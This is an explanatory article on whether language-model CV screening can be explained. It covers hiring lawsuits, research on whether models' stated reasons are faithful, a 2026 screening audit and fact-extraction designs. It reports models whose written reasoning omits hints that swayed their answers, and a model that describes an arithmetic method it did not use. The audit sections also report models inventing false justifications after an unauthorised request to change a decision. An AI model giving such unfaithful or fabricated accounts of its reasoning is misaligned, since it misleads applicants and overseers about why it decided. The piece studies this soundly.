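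Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." But since July 2025 it has used an algorithm to identify qualifying requests for local tax relief from people on low incomes, with an employee making the final decision, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Discharge advice tool*. The tool looks for people to help instead of people to investigate, which is closer to de Zwart's suggestion that the city search for residents who are entitled to welfare but never apply. However, it can help only people who have already sent in a request.

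## Job screening with language models: the strongest case that explanation is out of reach

Rating CVs with a language model is probably the strongest current case for the claim that a software decision can't be explained. Amsterdam's analysts could list the 15 features behind a Smart Check score, but an employer that uses a language model has no such list. The applicant supplies pages of free text, the model contains billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, and any written reason comes from the same system that produced the rating.

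### How employers use these systems

Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) puts the share that "allegedly" uses such tools to filter or rank candidates at roughly 90%. Neither figure measures how many employers use a language model to judge applicants.

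*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes two common uses of language models in job screening. Some products pull skills and job histories out of CVs so other software can match them to vacancies. Others assess each candidate against qualifications a recruiter has approved. A recruiter may still make the final choice, but the system influences which applications the recruiter looks at.

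### Two lawsuits over hiring software

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for jobs at PayPal through web pages run by Eightfold AI, a company that scores applicants for employers. She was not invited to an interview. She and another applicant sued Eightfold in January 2026.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* allege that Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 and that employers typically look only at people near the top. Applicants can't see the score or the data behind it, which allegedly include social media profiles, location and internet activity. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates share intentionally or that customers provide.

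The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also lets refused borrowers see their credit reports. An employer that uses a report covered by the Act must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it, and the reporting company must investigate disputed entries. Eightfold replies that it only makes software for employers' internal use, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. A judge heard arguments on 4 August but had not ruled by about the start of September, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

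The complaint also describes how the score works, based on a post by one of Eightfold's engineers. A language model first compares the wording of the CV with that of the job description. Other models calculate features such as the overlap in skills, the candidate's likely future job titles, and their similarity to people who have done the job well. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these features. The engineer calls this last step "explainable inference", and so doesn't present the score as inexplicable. The dispute is about whether applicants have a right to see the score.

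The older case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in 2023. Applicants allege that screening software from Workday, which has more than 11,500 clients, discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the applicants pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability or illness. An employer could truthfully cite "gaps in employment" in a rejection letter without either the employer or the applicant realising that medical leave had caused them.

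The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence. In late May a magistrate judge held that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand it from those customers. Some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to resolve this together. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

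Neither court has yet decided whether anyone could explain an individual rejection. Both cases are still about who has to disclose what.

### Why a CV is harder to explain than a credit file

A credit model receives labelled values, such as "missed payments: 2", while a language model receives sentences. It splits them into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces a rating of 55 in the same way as any other text.

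No single number in this process represents "three years of SQL". Applicants can word the same experience in hundreds of ways on a CV, and each word's effect depends on the words around it. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models Roy and colleagues tested, has about 120 billion adjustable numbers, and an applicant would learn even less from a list of them than from a credit agency's formula.

A language model can also write a fluent paragraph of reasons, which a credit model can't. If the rating comes first, the reasons can't have contributed to it. If the reasons come first, they can, but the model still has the whole CV in front of it when it produces the rating. The reasons are a full account of what determined the rating only if

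P(rating | CV, reasons) = P(rating | reasons)

Once the reasons are fixed, changing the rest of the CV must make no difference to the rating. An employer can test this by keeping the written reasons, changing the surname on the CV and asking for the rating again. If the rating changes, something outside the reasons affected it.

### Testing whether stated reasons match what influenced the answer

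Researchers have mostly tested this with planted hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the answer switches to the hinted one, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, so an honest account should mention it. The usual measure is

share admitted = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

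In early tests, language models' explanations often left out hints that had influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model hints such as sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

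Later in 2025 the evaluation group METR gave models hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. This is encouraging for monitoring models that have to plan something difficult, but it helps a rejected applicant less, because a surname or a famous employer can affect a rating without any written reasoning.

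Models may also mention some kinds of hint more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Such results also depend on who or what judges whether a text has admitted the hint, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). All these figures come from models that have since been replaced. They show that written reasons can leave out a real influence, but not how often today's models do so.

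In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models on hiring by giving them realistic details about an employer and CVs that differed only in names or other signs of race and gender. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, generally in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had affected the decisions.

### What a 2026 audit of CV screening found

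Roy and colleagues published a larger test of newer models in November 2026. They wrote a basic CV for each of 14 job descriptions that met every requirement of the job. They made 14 variants of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts checked a selection, and their agreement with the intended order averaged 81%. Four models each assessed all 210 CVs 20 times, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

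The researchers compared several ways of asking for a judgement, including a yes-or-no decision, a score from 0 to 100, and a label of "present", "absent" or "unclear" for each qualification. The results don't support assuming that these three answers express the same opinion, or that an employer can use the score to explain the decision and the labels to explain the score.

For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off score that best reproduced the model's yes-or-no decisions. The cut-off's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of acceptances and the share of rejections it reproduces, so 50% is no better than guessing.

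| Model | Best cut-off | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |

If an employer used DeepSeek's yes-or-no decisions and told rejected applicants that they scored below 73, the explanation would not match the decision in a substantial minority of cases. The employer should base the decision on the score itself, so that the explanation is true.

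The labels had a different weakness. All four models' labels reliably reflected an added preferred qualification, but the share of removed required qualifications they caught ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. Yet the overall judgements most sensitive to such changes were the scores from 0 to 100. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, although its yes-or-no decision was still to shortlist the CV every time. So a score can respond to missing evidence even when the labels don't show that it is missing. An employer that used MiniMax's labels to explain its scores could easily mislead people.

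In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, the model also gave some required qualifications more weight than others, although nobody had told it to. An applicant would need to know those weights to understand the score, and the employer never chose them.

When a model compared two CVs, it picked the stronger one more often if that CV came second. Two of the models picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. Applicants could not have learned about this order effect from an explanation that discussed only their skills.

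Names had no significant effect on scores on average, but some individual gaps were wide. GPT-OSS scored one version of an engineering CV at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. With a cut-off of 73, only the second would pass. The researchers picked this pair afterwards from many comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. An employer can test whether the name affects one applicant's score, without understanding the model, by running the CV 20 times under each name and comparing the averages.

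The team also examined the stated reasons when someone without permission asked the model to change a decision. In all 93 cases where the decision changed, a new problem appeared in the justification, such as a missing qualification described as met. When the decision stayed the same, this happened in 8 of 2,098 cases. Since the CV hadn't changed, reasons that supported the new decision were likely to be wrong. But it would still have been possible to record accurately that the applicant lacked the qualification and that someone had asked for an exception. Roy and colleagues checked the reasons against the CV and the rules, and make no claim about whether the reasons matched the model's internal calculation.

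### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to ignore the written reasons and study the calculation directly. Karvonen and Marks used it to reduce the bias they had found. They compared the model's internal numbers for CVs that suggested different races or genders, and found the direction in which those numbers tended to differ. They then fixed every CV at a neutral point along that direction:

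a′ = a − (a · u)u + (m · u)u

Here a is the list of internal numbers at one point in the calculation, u is the direction, scaled to length one, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The second term removes the CV's contribution along that direction, and the third replaces it with the neutral value. The gap in interview rates typically fell below one percentage point.

An employer could use the same technique on one rejection by running the CV with and without the edit. If the result changes, the direction associated with race or gender affected it, though that direction may also include things that only correlate with gender, such as attendance at a women's college. If the result stays the same, race or gender may still have affected it, because the model may carry the same information in another form.

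In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried to trace whole calculations. They built a more readable copy of parts of a Claude model, drew a diagram of which internal signals had led to an answer, and tested the diagram by suppressing signals in the original. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of signals estimated the sum while another calculated the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the researchers could tell only from the internal trace that the model had not used that method.

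The same research shows that such traces are far from providing an explanation that could go in a letter to an applicant. The method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts tested, captured only part of the calculation, and took hours of work for prompts of a few dozen words. A CV and a job description contain hundreds or thousands of words. Newer work such as *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to use a model's computation to detect unfaithful reasoning, which would be useful even if nobody could trace a complete decision.

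These methods need access to the model's internal numbers. An employer that runs an open-weight model has that access, because the developer has published those numbers. An employer that sends CVs to a vendor's private model would normally need a contract that gives it access or the right to have someone else run the test.

### Are employers asking more of software than of recruiters?

A human recruiter's brain is also a black box. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that people who demand a full account of an algorithm's workings hold it to a higher standard than they hold each other. When a manager explains a decision, people expect to hear what the manager believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at a similar level should be enough for software.

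Psychologists have found much evidence that people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. The CV-screening models were similarly biased toward whatever came last. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

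Recruiters' explanations can also leave out what influenced their decisions. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs, and those with typically white names received 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. The researchers needed thousands of CVs to reveal the pattern, and few of the recruiters would have given the name as their reason.

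The usual reply is that someone can question a recruiter and hold them responsible. A recruiter can say what "not a good fit" meant, admit to having skipped the second page, or change their mind when the applicant points to that page. They can also lose their job for lying. A language model can answer follow-up questions too, but those answers need checking just as its original explanation does, and it loses nothing if they are false.

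This reply is right about responsibility, though the employer is responsible whether a recruiter or a model does the screening. It is weaker on questioning, because a recruiter who sincerely gives the wrong reason will probably repeat it when asked again. Software is easier to test, because anyone with access to a model can give it the same CV 20 times under different names in a few minutes, whereas a recruiter would remember the first reading.

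The double-standard argument is therefore a good reason not to require a complete account of 120 billion numbers, but it doesn't justify accepting a model's written rationale without testing it, because an employer's reasons can be challenged in court too. In American discrimination cases, the applicant can try to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, for instance by showing that the employer hired people with the same supposed fault. Applying an equal standard to software would mean giving applicants a comparable way to test its reasons. Biased software could also affect far more applicants than a biased recruiter at one employer, because thousands of employers may use the same software.

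### Letting the model find facts and a rule do the scoring

An employer can avoid much of the difficulty by using the model only to find specific facts in the CV and copy out the passage that supports each one. An ordinary program then applies a published rule to those facts, and the system logs both steps. Roy and colleagues propose an architecture that similarly separates the candidate's evidence, the screening rules and the record of the assessment.

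Suppose an employer is hiring a software developer and publishes this rule, with an interview for anyone who reaches 70 points:

points = 10 × years of relevant experience (up to 5) + 20 for SQL + 20 for automated testing + 10 for Docker

SQL is a language for working with databases, and Docker is a tool for packaging software. Here is the log for an invented applicant:

| What the model looked for | Passage in the CV | Label | Points |
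|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | "Backend developer, parcel company, March 2023 to March 2025" | Relevant, 2 years | 20 |
| Relevant experience | "Assistant manager, family hotel, March 2021 to March 2023. Built and ran the booking database." | Not relevant | 0 |
| SQL | "Wrote SQL queries for monthly reports" | Present | 20 |
| Automated testing | "Added unit tests before each release" | Present | 20 |
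| Docker | None found | Absent | 0 |
| Total | | | 60 |

The program rejects the applicant for scoring 10 points too low. The employer can tell them so, list the five entries and invite corrections. The reasons now fully account for the score, because the program that calculates it doesn't receive the rest of the CV. Another program can check that each quoted passage appears in the CV, which catches invented evidence.

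But the decision depends on one judgement by the model. If the two years at the hotel count as relevant, the applicant has 80 points and gets an interview. The log shows that the model labelled the hotel job "not relevant", but not why. The label may have depended on the job title, or on something elsewhere in the CV. All the earlier doubts about language models apply to this label.

They apply to a much smaller question, though, and the applicant can argue about it, perhaps by replying that they had spent most of their time at the hotel writing software. The employer can also define the term in its rule, for example by counting any job in which the person spent at least half their time writing or maintaining software. This moves the judgement from the model to the employer, which can defend it. The CV doesn't state how the applicant divided their time, so the correct label under this definition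 would be "unclear", and the system should ask the applicant instead of guessing.

The system can remove the name and show the model one job at a time to keep irrelevant details from affecting the labels. Roy and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, since other parts of a CV can indicate someone's background. If a manager decides to interview the applicant anyway, the log should record an exception, and the labels should stay as they are. Changing them would lead a later reviewer to think the CV contained something it didn't.

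Applicants can easily fake an entry such as "SQL", so the employer needs a short test or an interview question to check the claims that matter most. Job adverts already list most of these requirements, which limits what else a cheat could learn from the published rule.

### How well such designs work, and what they cost

The audit's label results are the most direct evidence on the first step, and they are mixed. If a model detects only 26% of missing requirements, about three-quarters of the points a rule should withhold will go to people who haven't earned them. Those people are unlikely to complain, and the applicants they displace won't find out. Requiring a quotation should help, because the model must find a passage to copy, but Roy and colleagues didn't test that. Even the best model missed 13% of removals. An employer should therefore try several models on CVs for its own vacancies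 before choosing one, and have someone check a sample of the labels afterwards.

Errors also add up, as they do on a long COMPAS form. If each of the five entries in the example is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be right only 77% of the time. A language model's overall rating may contain as many mistakes, but nobody can locate them.

Evidence on the second step, replacing the model's overall judgement with a rule, comes mostly from other tasks. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built image systems that first identified features a person could name, such as wing colour, and then predicted the result from those features alone. This did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays. In identifying 200 bird species, the error rate rose from about 17.5% to 24% when they trained the two stages separately. Predictions improved when a person corrected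 features the system had got wrong, much as a rejected applicant's correction would improve the score.

Josh Ludan and colleagues tried a version for text in 2023. A language model proposed concepts and rated each text on them, and a simple weighted formula turned the ratings into a prediction. Across 12 sets of texts, the system could rival GPT-4 prompted with a few examples, but it did less well than a version of GPT-3.5 trained for each task. The loss of accuracy therefore varies, as it does for readable models of tables. These language models are old by now, and neither these tests nor the audit of CV screening measured whether the people a system selected turned out to be good at their jobs. Until an employer measures this, it can't show that a model's overall rating of a CV is more accurate than a rule.

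The design doesn't work for some qualities. An employer may want to know whether a cover letter is persuasive, or whether an unusual career suggests promise. If it breaks persuasiveness into ten countable facts, it will probably measure something else. *Lie to Me* makes a similar point about methods that turn a reasoning problem into symbols, which avoid the question of faithfulness in structured tasks but don't extend to open-ended ones. The employer can still have a language model rate the letter, and can rerun the model to confirm that a particular change would have altered the rating, but it can't offer the model's own account as a reliable explanation. If the applicant is entitled to reasons, a person should read the letter, make the decision, and take responsibility for it.
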